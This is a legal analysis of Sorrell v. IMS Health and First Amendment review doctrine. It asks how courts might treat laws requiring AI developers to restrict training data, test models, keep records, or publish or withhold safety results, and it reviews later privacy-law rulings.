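# Sorrell v. IMS Health's claim that information is speech, and what it means for regulating AI model development

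## How free speech review works and which AI duties it might reach

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech." It binds the federal government and, through the Fourteenth Amendment, the states. It applies when a government forces someone to speak as well as when it silences someone. A person or company that thinks a law violates the amendment can sue, and a court may block the law.

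In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law on the sale and marketing use of pharmacy records. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that, for First Amendment purposes, "the creation and dissemination of information are speech" (quoted in the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Sorrell v. IMS Health (2011)*). Building an AI model largely consists of gathering information, processing it and writing down the results. Read as broadly as possible, this information-as-speech statement would therefore turn many laws about building models into laws about speech.

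How far Sorrell limits the regulation of AI model development depends on three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the First Amendment applies to the activity, how strictly a judge should review the law if it does, and whether the law survives that review. A developer who shows that the First Amendment applies can still lose if the law survives review.

### Coverage

The first question, which lawyers call coverage, is whether the First Amendment applies at all. The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024) describes speech as including the written and spoken word, photographs, video, the acts of creating and spreading them, and the editorial work of selecting and arranging other people's speech. Conduct is also covered if it is communicative enough, such as burning a flag at a protest. Most conduct isn't, and the Supreme Court saw no First Amendment issue when officials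 enforced a general public health law against premises that happened to house a bookstore.

Some of a company's activities can be speech while others are not. The Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws on how social media platforms moderate posts. Justice Elena Kagan explained that a business forced to carry other people's messages has a First Amendment claim only if it is engaged in expression of its own. Choosing who marches in a parade is expression, but a law school is not speaking when it lets recruiters interview its students. Kagan added that a platform might be speaking when it curates a feed but not when it transmits direct messages. AI development may likewise be speech at some steps and not at others, so it is not much use to ask whether the whole process is speech.

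Coverage is not a promise of protection, either. Fraud, defamation and incitement all consist of words, and governments have always punished them.

### What a law is directed at

How strictly a judge reviews a law that restricts speech depends mostly on why the law applies. A content-based law applies because of the subject or message of what someone says. The Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), which upheld Texas's age checks for pornographic websites, restates the usual rule that such laws are presumptively unconstitutional. Laws that favor one opinion over another are even more suspect. A speaker-based law burdens some speakers and spares others, which matters most when lawmakers single people out because of what they are likely to say. The Court's *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc.* (2011) found Vermont's law both content-based and speaker-based. A neutrally worded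 law can also be unconstitutional. Justice Kennedy's opinion in *Sorrell* gives the example of a government that wants to stop an upcoming demonstration and passes a law requiring two years' notice for any parade permit.

Many laws affect speech only as a side effect of regulating conduct or commerce, which lawyers call an incidental burden. Kennedy's examples in *Sorrell* include a ban on race-based hiring, which means an employer must take down a "White Applicants Only" sign, and an ordinance against outdoor fires, which may stop someone from burning a flag. Courts review these laws far less strictly than laws that target speech. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites*, the justices have sometimes applied intermediate scrutiny to them and sometimes something close to the weakest test.

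In *Chiles v. Salazar* (March 2026), the Supreme Court limited a defense that governments like to use, that a law regulates conduct and affects speech only incidentally. Colorado had defended its ban on "conversion therapy" for minors this way, calling it a regulation of treatment. The Court rejected that defense 8–1 as applied to a counselor who only talks with clients. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that judges should ask whether a law restricts speech only because the speech is integrally related to unlawful conduct, or restricts expressive conduct only for reasons unrelated to its content. Colorado's law did neither as applied to this counselor.

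### The levels of review

The table lists the levels of review from weakest to strictest, following the Supreme Court in *Paxton* and the Congressional Research Service. Two are named after the cases that created them. *Zauderer* (1985) concerned disclosures in a lawyer's advertising, and *Central Hudson* (1980) concerned an electric utility's advertising. Both deal with commercial speech, which is speech that proposes a transaction or relates solely to the economic interests of the speaker and audience.

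| Level | Where it usually applies | What must be true for the law to stand |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | Conduct that is not speech; unprotected speech such as fraud | Some conceivable set of facts would make the law rational |
| Zauderer test | Disclosures that a law compels from businesses | The disclosure is factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to preventing deception (some courts accept other aims), and not unduly burdensome |
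| Central Hudson test | Limits on lawful, non-misleading commercial speech; some compelled disclosures that fail to qualify for Zauderer | The government has a substantial interest, and the law directly advances it by means no more extensive than necessary |
| Other intermediate scrutiny | Content-neutral laws; conduct that mixes speech with action | The law advances an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary |
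| Strict scrutiny | Content-based laws outside commercial speech | The law is the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling interest |

Heightened scrutiny is a loose term for any review stricter than rational basis, including both intermediate and strict scrutiny. Kennedy used the term in *Sorrell* without saying which he meant, as the Congressional Research Service points out, and the ambiguity remains.

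Laws rarely fail rational basis review. Any plausible reason for the law is enough, even one that a judge thinks up, and the government does not have to prove anything.

Sources differ on how strict the Zauderer test is. The Congressional Research Service's *The First Amendment* puts it between rational basis and intermediate scrutiny, while Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, describes it as a form of rational basis review. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, say that most disclosure laws survive once a court decides that the test applies, though this is a reading of the cases and not a count. A judge who finds a disclosure controversial will move to a stricter test, so the laws that reach Zauderer review have already passed the difficult part. *The Compelled Commercial Speech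 Cases* argues that no one can show that Zauderer is the more lenient test overall, although nearly everyone believes it is.

Valeska (2026), in *Intermediate Scrutiny as Proportionality Review in First Amendment Doctrine*, collected 434 federal appeals decisions from 2006 to 2025 that applied intermediate scrutiny. The government won 60 percent of them. It won 65 percent of the cases about content-neutral laws but only 45 percent of those about commercial speech, which is odd because commercial speech is supposed to get less protection. Overall, challengers won 40 percent of the time, compared with about 27 percent in an earlier study covering 1983 to 2005. These rates cover only disputes that someone thought worth appealing, and Valeska counted a case as a loss for the government if the challenger obtained any relief at all, so they are not the odds facing a newly passed law.

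The opinions better explain why laws fail review. Valeska describes *Safelite v. Jepsen* (2014), in which Connecticut had barred insurance claims administrators from recommending an affiliated repair shop unless they also named a competitor. The state said it was protecting consumer choice. The appeals court wanted evidence, but found testimony that the previous rules had produced no consumer complaints. It also noted that the state could simply have required administrators to disclose the affiliation. Similarly, the Congressional Research Service explains that a government restricting speech to prevent a future harm must show that the danger is in fact serious and that the measure will materially help. Nearly all AI safety laws are preventive in this way.

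Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny at the Supreme Court. In *Paxton*, the Court said it had only once upheld a law under strict scrutiny in a First Amendment case. That case was *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), about a federal ban on giving material support to foreign terrorist organizations, and the justices relied on the deference they owe the executive branch on national security. Lower courts have upheld laws more often. Adam Winkler's *Fatal in Theory and Strict in Fact*, a census of published federal decisions from 1990 to 2003, found that 22 percent of speech restrictions survived strict scrutiny. That figure is old, and most of today's justices joined the Court after 2003.

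### Facial and as-applied challenges

A challenger also has to choose how much of the law to attack. In an as-applied challenge, a party argues that the law is unconstitutional in its own case, and a win usually helps that party alone. The counselor in *Chiles* brought one. She accepted that Colorado could ban physical techniques such as electric shocks and objected only to the ban on talk. In a facial challenge, a party asks the court to strike down the law, or a provision of it, for everyone.

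Facial challenges are hard to win. Under *Moody*, a judge must first work out everything the law covers, then decide which applications violate the First Amendment, and finally ask whether those are substantial in number compared with the legitimate ones. The lower courts in *Moody* had skipped most of this. They had considered Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage, but no one had worked out whether the Florida and Texas laws also reached Gmail's filters or customer reviews on Etsy. The Supreme Court sent both cases back.

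Facial challenges to AI statutes raise the same problem. A law on training data might cover a chatbot company, a hospital that adapts a model to read scans, and a studio that generates art for games. A developer challenging the law on its face would have to account for how it applies to all of them. If that challenge fails, another company can still bring an as-applied challenge later.

### How developers make a model

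To build a model, a developer first collects text, images, computer code or other material from the web, licensed archives or its own users. It then removes duplicates, junk and anything it does not want the model to learn.

The next step is the training run. A model is essentially a long list of numbers called weights. During training, software runs data through the model, measures how wrong its predictions are (for a language model, predictions of the next word or piece of a word) and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times, often for weeks, on thousands of chips. A shorter round of training, called fine-tuning, then shapes how the model responds to people, including which requests it refuses.

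Developers check the trained model with evaluations, which are structured tests of what it can do or how it behaves, with recorded results. An evaluation might consist of several hundred virology questions, or of a simulated company network that the model tries to break into. After a bad result, the developer may revisit the data or train the model further. Staff describe what they did and found in safety documentation, which includes safety frameworks, risk assessments, model reports and, later, incident reports. Finally, the developer releases the model, either by selling access to a copy on its own servers or by publishing the weights for anyone to download.

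Training a model looks much like manufacturing, while writing a risk assessment looks like speech. Collecting data and publishing weights are harder to classify.

### Five kinds of development duty

A development duty is a legal obligation that governs how an AI developer trains, tests, documents or reports on a model. These duties fall into five kinds. The examples are invented, and all are meant to keep AI from helping someone make a biological weapon.

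- Limits on training: a developer may not train a model on the genetic sequences of listed pathogens.
- Duties to test: before release, a developer must test whether its model helps a novice produce a listed pathogen.
- Duties to keep records or report to government: a developer must keep the results for five years and send a copy to a state health agency.
- Duties to publish: a developer must post a summary of the results on its website.
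- Bans on publishing: no one may publish the transcript of a test in which a model gave usable instructions.

A court could treat these rules in very different ways. The state would defend the limit on training as a regulation of conduct, like a rule about which ingredients a factory may use. If the judge agreed, the law would face rational basis review, or at most intermediate scrutiny. The developer would cite *Sorrell* and add that the rule restricts data based on its subject. Both sides would argue the same points about the duty to test, but the developer's case would be weaker because that duty doesn't deprive anyone of information.

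A duty to report privately to an agency may still fail free speech review, even though it seems milder than a duty to publish. In 2021, in a case that Valeska discusses, the Supreme Court rejected California's demand that charities give the state their donors' names, partly because officials could show little use for the lists. The justices applied "exacting scrutiny," a standard related to intermediate scrutiny. The decision is more a warning to legislators than a close match, because donor lists involve freedom of association and virology scores do not.

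Whether the duty to publish survives review may depend on how it is drafted. California and New York already require large developers to publish safety frameworks. A court might apply Zauderer review to a required summary of plain facts about a product, though a more skeptical judge might apply the Central Hudson test. A duty to state opinions can fare much worse. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe a California law that required online businesses to report on the risks their products pose to children. The federal appeals court for the western states blocked it under strict scrutiny, reasoning that it made companies "opine" on harmful content.

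The ban on publishing forbids people to communicate about a named subject, so it is content-based on almost any reading and would probably face strict scrutiny. The government's best precedent would be *Humanitarian Law Project*, where the Court deferred to the government on national security. Calling the ban a rule about laboratory conduct would not help much after *Chiles*, because judges now look at whether the law regulates speech in the case before them.

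## What the Supreme Court decided in Sorrell

### The trade in prescription records

Drug companies send salespeople to doctors' offices with free samples and medical studies, a practice the industry calls detailing. The visits are expensive, so companies mostly use them to promote brand-name drugs still under patent. They spent roughly $4 billion on detailing in 2000, according to the First Circuit's *IMS Health, Inc. v. Ayotte* (2008), a federal appeals ruling on a New Hampshire law much like Vermont's. The average primary care doctor dealt with at least 28 detailers a week.

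A detailer sells more when she knows what a doctor already prescribes. Pharmacies learn the prescriber's name whenever they fill a prescription, and many sell their records to companies known as data miners. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire in *IMS Health Incorporated v. Ayotte* (2007), the data miners remove anything that identifies patients before the records leave the pharmacy, then combine the rest with other data. Two of these companies, IMS Health and Verispan, together handled several billion prescriptions a year.

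The finished reports show what each doctor prescribes. Data miners lease these reports to drug manufacturers under nondisclosure agreements. A detailer can then pick out the doctors who favor a competitor's drug, or who are quick to try new drugs, and adjust the sales pitch. Many doctors never find out that the detailer has this information.

### What Vermont restricted

Vermont passed its Prescription Confidentiality Law in 2007. The central provision restricted three operations on records that identify the prescribing doctor, unless the doctor consented:

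- Sale: pharmacies, health insurers and similar businesses could not sell the records.
- Disclosure for marketing: the same businesses could not let anyone use the records to market a drug.
- Use for marketing: drug manufacturers and their salespeople could not use the records to market a drug.

The law made exceptions that let businesses share the records for health care research, for checking whether doctors followed an insurer's list of preferred drugs, for educational messages to patients about treatment, and for law enforcement. Vermont told the lower courts that the ban on sale covered only sales for marketing. At the Supreme Court, it argued for the first time that the ban covered every sale outside the exceptions. Justice Kennedy called the switch troubling but accepted the new reading for the sake of argument, because he thought the law failed either way.

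Vermont said it wanted to protect medical privacy, improve public health and hold down costs. The legislature also gave franker reasons in the act, finding that the goals of drug marketing were "often in conflict with the goals of the state" and that the "marketplace for ideas" about medicines was frequently one-sided. The same act funded a program to teach doctors about cost-effective drugs, including brand-name drugs coming off patent. These passages badly hurt Vermont's case in court.

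Three data miners and an association of brand-name drug manufacturers sued. A federal trial judge upheld the law, but the Second Circuit, the appeals court that covers Vermont, reversed.

### Information as beef jerky

The First Circuit, which covers most of New England, had already ruled the other way. In *Ayotte*, Judge Bruce Selya wrote that New Hampshire's law regulated conduct. He reasoned that the data miners were harvesting, refining and selling a commodity, and that selling information "instead of, say, beef jerky" did not make every regulation of their business a restriction on speech.

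Selya accepted that dry data can be protected speech. But he pointed out that price-fixing agreements, communications that further a crime and remarks that create a hostile workplace also consist of words, and courts do not apply First Amendment review to laws against them. The Supreme Court had never explained why. Selya reasoned that these laws mainly regulate conduct, and that any speech they affect has almost no informational value. He thought the sale of prescribing histories for detailing belonged in the same group. Doctors already know what they prescribe, so the sales told them nothing new. The data miners also remained free to gather and analyze the records, and to publish or sell them for any purpose except detailing. Selya therefore applied rational basis review, which the data miners conceded the law would pass.

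Selya also wrote that even if the law restricted commercial speech, it survived the Central Hudson test because it would help contain costs. New Hampshire had offered evidence that detailing raises spending on drugs, that prescribing histories make detailing more effective, and that the extra spending does not make patients healthier. He admitted that the evidence on the second point was "less formidable."

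Only data miners had sued in New Hampshire, and Selya refused to let them assert anyone else's rights. He wrote that the speech the law affected was mainly between detailers and doctors, and that a ruling on that speech would have to wait for "a proper plaintiff." The manufacturers' association, which sued in Vermont, was such a plaintiff.

The First Circuit upheld Maine's law in 2010, in a case usually cited as *IMS Health v. Mills* but listed in some databases as *IMS Health, Inc. v. Rowe*. The court treated *Ayotte* as binding and repeated both of its grounds. Maine's law was somewhat different from the one in *Ayotte*. *First Circuit Keeps Prescription Drug Histories Private in Maine* (Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts, 2010) lists as one reason for the ruling that the law protected doctors' choice to avoid unwanted solicitations based on their data. The Supreme Court took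 the Vermont case to settle the disagreement between the two appeals courts.

### The majority's reasoning

The Court ruled against Vermont 6–3. The page numbers below refer to volume 564 of the *United States Reports*, the official edition of the Court's opinions.

Kennedy began with the speakers and speech the law targeted (563–566). Whether someone could buy the records depended largely on what they planned to say. A group sending educational messages could get them, but a marketer could not. A university could apparently use them to argue for generic drugs, while a manufacturer could not use them to argue for its own brand. The legislature's findings confirmed that this was deliberate. Manufacturers were also almost the only paying customers for the data, so in practice the law fell on them alone. Kennedy concluded that the law went beyond singling out a subject and discriminated against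 a viewpoint. He added that burdening speech because of its content requires the same justification as banning it, so heightened scrutiny applied.

Vermont's first argument against applying that scrutiny was that its law merely regulated commerce (566–567). Kennedy agreed that laws directed at commerce may burden speech incidentally, but said that this one was directed at certain content and aimed at particular speakers. He also quoted Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's dissent in *Lochner v. New York* (1905), where the Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. Holmes had objected that the Constitution does not enact *Social Statics*, a book by the philosopher Herbert Spencer that argued for minimal government. Kennedy added, "It does enact the First Amendment."

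Vermont next argued that the law only limited access to information (567–570). The state said that pharmacies collected the records because regulations required it, so the records resembled government files, and that governments have some freedom to decide who sees their files. It relied on *Los Angeles Police Department v. United Reporting Publishing Corp.* (1999), in which the Court had rejected a facial challenge to limits on access to government-held information. Kennedy distinguished that case on two grounds. First, the pharmacy records were in private hands, so Vermont was threatening to punish private parties for passing on information they already had. Second, and more important in his view, these challengers said, "with good reason," that the law burdened their own speech, whereas the company in the earlier case had relied on the rights of others.

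The last of these defenses was that selling, transferring and using data are conduct, not speech (570–571). Kennedy contrasted the First Circuit's comparison of the data to beef jerky with the view of the courts below, which had compared Vermont's law to a ban on selling cookbooks, laboratory results or train schedules. The statement that information is speech appears here, but Kennedy declined to rest the case on it. He wrote that Vermont's law could be compared with a law that prohibits trade magazines from buying or using ink. Ink is not speech, but taking it away from one kind of publisher burdens what that publisher can say.

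Kennedy then considered whether the law survived review (571–580). He said the result would be the same under the Central Hudson test or a stricter one, and he applied Central Hudson, the more lenient of the two, with the burden on Vermont to justify its law.

The Court found that the law did little to protect privacy. Pharmacies could share the records with anyone for any reason except marketing, and insurers, researchers, journalists and the state could use them (572–573). Kennedy called the doctors' options a "contrived choice" because consenting let anyone use their records, while refusing still let the speakers Vermont preferred use them (574). Doctors who felt harassed by salespeople could decline to meet them (575).

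Kennedy accepted that improving health and lowering costs might be proper goals, but he rejected Vermont's method, which was to change what doctors prescribed by making one side less persuasive. Vermont did not claim that detailing was false or misleading. Detailing was aimed at doctors, who are experienced professionals, and some of them had testified that they found targeted visits very helpful (577–579). The state could answer the drug companies through its own education program, but it could not "hamstring the opposition" (578).

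Kennedy also suggested that Vermont might have had a stronger case if it had adopted "a more coherent policy," allowing sale or disclosure in only a few narrow and well-justified circumstances (573). His example was HIPAA, the federal health privacy statute, and he said such a law would present "quite a different case." Near the end of the opinion he repeated that a law of this type might put the state in a stronger position (580), but he did not say that it would be constitutional.

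Surprisingly, this advice suggests that Vermont's chances would have improved if it had restricted more communication. That makes sense if the main defect was favoritism, because a law that closes the records to nearly everyone is hard to explain as an attempt to help one side of a debate, and it actually protects confidentiality. It makes less sense if the main defect was that Vermont stopped people from sharing information at all.

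### Breyer's dissent

Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Elena Kagan, thought the majority had mistaken ordinary business regulation for censorship (580–603). In his view, Vermont's law affected expression only by depriving companies of data that could help them write better sales messages. It neither forbade nor required anyone to say anything (585). He would have asked whether the harm to speech was out of proportion to the law's legitimate regulatory aims, and would have given those aims significant weight.

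Much of Breyer's dissent consists of examples of rules that limit how data may be used. A car dealer who obtains credit scores from customers seeking loans may not use credit data to look for new customers. A utilities commission might let gas companies share household usage data with researchers trying to lower energy costs, but forbid them to sell it to makers of gas stoves (587). Breyer also argued that regulation is inherently content-based and speaker-based. The Food and Drug Administration oversees what companies say about drugs, not furniture, and electricity regulators oversee what utilities say about electricity (589–590). If those features triggered heightened scrutiny, he argued, judges would have to apply it "early and often" (591).

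Kennedy's opinion does not really answer this. The legislature's hostile findings set Vermont's law apart from most of Breyer's examples, but Kennedy also relied on the law's text, which names a subject and a class of companies, as many regulatory statutes do. Breyer also pointed out that most regulation starts from disagreement with an industry's conduct, so Vermont's stated purpose of changing that conduct does not distinguish its law either.

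Breyer's argument about where the data came from is weaker. He wrote that the information existed "only by virtue of government regulation," and that the Court had never found that the First Amendment bars restrictions on using information gathered under a regulatory mandate (586, 588). But pharmacies also have commercial reasons to keep the prescriber's name. *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, an article published by the libertarian Cato Institute, notes that medical insurers generally require the name before paying their share of a drug's cost.

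Breyer would also have upheld the law under the Central Hudson test, and he disputed the majority's facts. He found no evidence in the record that anyone in Vermont was circulating the data widely, since other pharmacy rules already forbade most disclosure. He also found no evidence that the state or anyone else there was using it to promote generics to individual doctors (593–595). On this account, the law permitted the favoritism that troubled Kennedy, but nobody was practicing it. Breyer also objected that the "more coherent policy," under which almost nobody could have the data, would burden the spread of information more heavily, so it could hardly count as a less restrictive alternative (600).

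Breyer closed by warning that the majority had at best opened "a Pandora's Box" of First Amendment challenges to ordinary regulation, and at worst revived *Lochner*, with judges substituting their own economic views for those of elected legislatures (602–603). Most of his argument concerns how strictly courts review a law once speech is involved. He spent little time on whether data is itself speech, because he assumed, as Kennedy did in the end, that the speech at stake was the sales pitch.

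### Holding or dictum

A court's holding is the part of its ruling that it needed to reach the result, and it binds lower courts. The rest is dictum, which lower courts may take seriously but do not have to follow. If Sorrell's statement that information is speech is dictum, a company challenging a law on data still has to argue that the First Amendment covers the data, which a holding would have settled.

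The wording favors the company. Kennedy wrote that the Court "has held" that creating and disseminating information are speech. On the next page he referred to "the rule that information is speech" and described Vermont as asking for an exception to it, which implies that the rule exists. The statement also answers a defense that Vermont had raised and that the First Circuit had accepted as its main ground in *Ayotte*. It would be strange for the Court to take a case to settle a disagreement between appeals courts and then leave one court's main ground standing.

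Another passage in the opinion gives some support to the claim that information is speech. Kennedy wrote that a person's right to speak is implicated when the government restrains how they use or disseminate information they possess (568). He was discussing pharmacies and other private holders of the records. Pharmacies were not trying to persuade doctors of anything, so the passage treats handing over data as something close to speech in its own right. The official summary of the case also lists the statement that information is speech as part of the holding, but the Court's reporter of decisions writes those summaries and they have no legal force.

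But after citing his authorities, Kennedy concluded only that there is "a strong argument" that prescriber-identifying information is speech. Judges do not usually describe a point they have decided as a strong argument. He then said there was no need to consider Vermont's request for an exception, and that the Court could resolve the case "even assuming, as the State argues, that prescriber-identifying information is a mere commodity" (571). Since the Court could strike down the law on that assumption, it did not need to decide that the data was speech.

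Courts sometimes give two independent reasons for a result, and both can be binding. Selya did this in *Ayotte*, where he concluded that the law regulated conduct and then gave an alternative ground. In *Sorrell*, Kennedy raised the question of whether the data was speech and indicated which way he leaned, but he ruled against Vermont on a ground that made the answer unnecessary, so his view on that question was not a second reason for the result.

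In the ink comparison, when a state bars trade magazines from buying ink, the injured speaker is the magazine. The ink seller may lose money, but no one would say the state had censored it. The manufacturers in *Sorrell* were in the magazine's position, and they were parties to the case. The Court could therefore rule for the challengers based on the manufacturers' speech, without deciding whether data miners speak when they lease out a database. The First Circuit could not have ruled on that basis, because the only plaintiffs before it were data miners, who were in the ink seller's position.

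Lawyers disagreed about this from the start. Within days of the decision, a note from the law firm Gibson Dunn (2011) said the Court had "suggested" a strong argument that the information was speech. Bhagwat (2012), in *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, wrote that the Court had touched on the broader question of whether a flat restriction on disclosing data abridges free speech, but had avoided it by focusing on the fact that Vermont had targeted marketing. *The Dog That Did Bark*, a reply on the website of Hunton, a law firm that represented the data miners, disputes this reading.

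Bhagwat's reading is more persuasive. *Sorrell* establishes that a state may not withhold information from speakers it disfavors in order to weaken their message, even if the information is a commodity. The broader statement that information is speech is dictum as applied to data, though lower courts tend to give a lot of weight to deliberate dictum from six justices.

Another problem with calling the statement a holding is that Kennedy presented it as a report of what the Court had already held. Its authority therefore depends partly on whether the earlier cases support it.

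### The cases Kennedy cited

Kennedy cited three cases for the statement. In the first, *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), someone secretly recorded a cell phone call between two teachers' union officials during a pay dispute. The tape reached a radio host, who played it on the air. Federal law prohibited people from disclosing a call if they had reason to know it was intercepted illegally. The Supreme Court called this prohibition a regulation of "pure speech" and held that the First Amendment protected the host. It compared handing over the tape to handing out a pamphlet, because the purpose was to convey the recorded words.

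*Bartnicki* solidly supports the claim that disseminating information is speech, although Justice John Paul Stevens called the question "novel and narrow" and relied on the fact that the call concerned a public issue. The case does not support the claim that creating information is speech, because the eavesdropper created the recording, and the Court expressly said that its ruling did not protect people who obtain information unlawfully.

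Stevens also distinguished the ban on disclosing intercepted calls from the ban on using them, and treated the ban on use as a regulation of conduct. His examples included a company that uses an intercepted call to create a competing product and an investor who uses one to trade securities. Vermont's law also restricted use, but Kennedy, who had joined the *Bartnicki* majority, did not discuss the distinction. The two cases can be reconciled, because Vermont restricted the use of data in talking to doctors, while most of the examples in *Bartnicki* involve using information to do something other than speak. But that explanation depends on what the user does with the information, so it does not help someone who argues that every use of information is speech.

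In the second case, *Rubin v. Coors Brewing Co.* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on printing alcohol content on beer labels. The government feared that brewers would compete by making stronger beer. Kennedy cited the case for the point that information on beer labels is speech, but on the page he cited, Justice Clarence Thomas simply noted that both parties agreed the information was commercial speech, then applied the Central Hudson test. The dispute was about whether Coors could tell customers how much alcohol was in its beer, and no one had tried to stop the company from measuring it.

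*Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985) involved the business most like a data miner's. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit reporting agency, compiled financial information about companies and sold it to subscribers, who had to keep it confidential. It sent five of them a report that wrongly said a construction contractor had filed for bankruptcy, and the contractor sued for defamation. The opinion that Kennedy cited, by Justice Lewis Powell, had only three votes. It treated the credit report as speech, but speech on a purely private matter, which has reduced constitutional value. The contractor could therefore recover presumed and punitive damages without proving that the agency knew the report was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

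This case supports First Amendment coverage for commercial data but suggests that the protection may be weak, and a data company that relies on the case for the first point has to contend with the second. Dun & Bradstreet had created a report, but the contractor was suing over what the agency had told its subscribers. No one asked whether the First Amendment would have protected the agency's work in compiling the file if it had never sent the report.

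None of the three cases concerned the creation of information apart from its communication, and neither did *Sorrell*. Vermont's law made it harder for data miners to buy raw records and nearly pointless to compile reports for detailers, but it did not forbid anyone to compile a report.

Kennedy comes closest to arguing that creating information is protected when he says that facts are "the beginning point" for much of the speech that matters most (570). This makes sense, because a right to publish findings would mean little if the government could forbid people to find anything out. It gives courts a reason to worry about laws that restrict the supply of facts, but it doesn't show that every step in producing a fact is speech. The ink comparison has the same limit. It protects a speaker who needs the ink, and it worked in *Sorrell* because the state had singled out particular speakers.

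An AI developer can rely on *Bartnicki* to defend publishing test results, whatever the status of Kennedy's sentence. But to challenge a rule about how it trains or tests a model, it has to rely on the word "creation," and Kennedy cited no case that had decided whether creating information is speech.

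## Privacy laws that restrict selling, sharing and using data

Many privacy laws stop a company from passing on true facts that it lawfully holds, so they are a more direct test than most laws of Kennedy's statement that the "dissemination" of information is speech. Since 2011, background-check companies, magazine publishers, internet providers and data brokers have challenged such laws under the First Amendment. Judges have usually treated the laws as restrictions on speech but have still upheld many of them.

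### Two readings of Sorrell

The dispute is older than *Sorrell*. *No Exit*, Hans's essay marking the decision's tenth anniversary, traces it to a 2000 article by law professor Eugene Volokh. Volokh argued that rules against sharing personal information restrict speech, that the doctrines on commercial speech and private matters don't fit these rules well, and that stretching the doctrines to cover them would endanger other speech. Law professor Neil Richards replied in 2005 that privacy laws either don't restrict protected speech or do so in ways that existing doctrine permits.

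Both sides can draw on *Sorrell*. On the broad reading, any law that restricts the transfer of data restricts speech, because disseminating information is speech and handing over data disseminates information. Data brokers have defended this position in litigation over a New Jersey law, described in *Atlas Data Privacy Corp., et al. v. We Inform LLC, et al.* by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group that takes the other side.

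The broad reading became more threatening to privacy law after *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), a case about a town's rules for outdoor signs. The Supreme Court held that a law is content-based if its text draws distinctions by topic, even if lawmakers had innocent motives. A privacy law has to specify which information it protects, such as medical records or video rentals. If every transfer of data is speech, and naming a type of data makes a law content-based, then most privacy laws would face strict scrutiny unless an exception applied.

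*Brief of Amicus Curiae Electronic Privacy Information Center* (Butler, Iorio and McBrien, 2025) argues for the narrow reading, that *Sorrell* held only that the First Amendment applies when a state restricts data to burden a viewpoint it dislikes. On this reading, the data itself was only an "instrumentality" of speech, like the ink in Kennedy's example. The brief argues that information becomes speech when it is part of a larger communication, like the recorded phone call in *Bartnicki*. The price on a beer label informs shoppers, but sending the same price to a credit card company to complete a purchase looks more like ordinary business conduct.

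This account explains the ink comparison well but makes the holding too narrow, because viewpoint discrimination was not Kennedy's only objection to Vermont's law. Two older cases that Butler and colleagues cite as examples of viewpoint discrimination did not really involve it. In *City of Cincinnati v. Discovery Network* (1993), the city was concerned about clutter and ordered publishers to remove newsracks holding commercial handbills, but let newspapers keep theirs. In *Minneapolis Star* (1983), Minnesota taxed paper and ink in a way that fell mainly on a few large newspapers, and the Supreme Court found no sign that the state wanted to punish their opinions. Both measures failed because they treated some publications worse than others without a good enough reason.

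Butler and colleagues also make too much of the brokers' statement that their data "facilitates" commerce and political organizing when they treat it as an admission that the brokers don't speak themselves. Speech can facilitate other activities, as a newspaper's election coverage does for political organizing.

Richards offered a more careful version in 2015. As Hans summarizes it, Richards compared *Sorrell* with *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), where the Supreme Court struck down a ban on certain hateful displays. The justices accepted that a city may ban fighting words, which are insults likely to provoke violence, but not single out those whose message it dislikes. Similarly, a state might be free to regulate the sale of data but not to use that power against one side of a debate. Richards also drew an analogy to equal protection law, where statutes routinely sort people into groups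 and judges are suspicious only of certain kinds of sorting, such as by race. He thought judges in free speech cases should likewise be suspicious only of discrimination that threatens debate.

Richards explains well why *Sorrell* was decided as it was, but his account does not show how a lower court could uphold a privacy law despite *Reed*. That case, decided the year his account was published, treats laws that draw distinctions by topic as inherently suspect.

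### Data that one business sells to another

Most of the rulings that upheld privacy laws did so by treating the data as commercial speech. They build on *Dun & Bradstreet*, which concerned a credit report.

The leading appeals decision, *Trans Union v. FTC* (2001), came before *Sorrell*. A credit bureau was selling marketers lists of names and addresses of people selected based on their finances. The Fair Credit Reporting Act restricted these sales, and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the restriction. According to Butler and colleagues, the court reasoned that the lists interested only the seller and its customers, and were even more private than the report in *Dun & Bradstreet* because they described individuals instead of companies.

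*Trans Union* is more vulnerable to a challenge based on *Sorrell* than the brief suggests. Much as Vermont did, Congress restricted the use of information for marketing while allowing the same kind of information to be shared for other purposes, in this case decisions about loans and jobs. The best distinction is that Congress was protecting consumers' financial privacy rather than trying to give the marketers' opponents an advantage in a debate.

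In *King v. General Information Services* (2012), a job applicant sued a background-check company for reporting old charges. Another part of the same act generally bars such companies from reporting arrests and other unfavorable information more than seven years old, although they may report convictions. The company argued that *Sorrell* made this limit unconstitutional. A federal trial court in Pennsylvania read *Sorrell* as leaving the Central Hudson test in place, applied that test and upheld the limit. Butler and colleagues quote the court's reasons for treating the reports as commercial speech: the company sold them for profit, its customers used them to make business decisions, and the reports did "not significantly contribute to public dialogue."

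Like Vermont's law, the seven-year limit in *King* singles out a subject (here, unfavorable information of a certain age) and a class of companies. If those two features were enough to condemn a law, the limit would have been hard to defend. But it is implausible that Congress kept a decade-old arrest out of a job applicant's file to weaken one side of a public debate.

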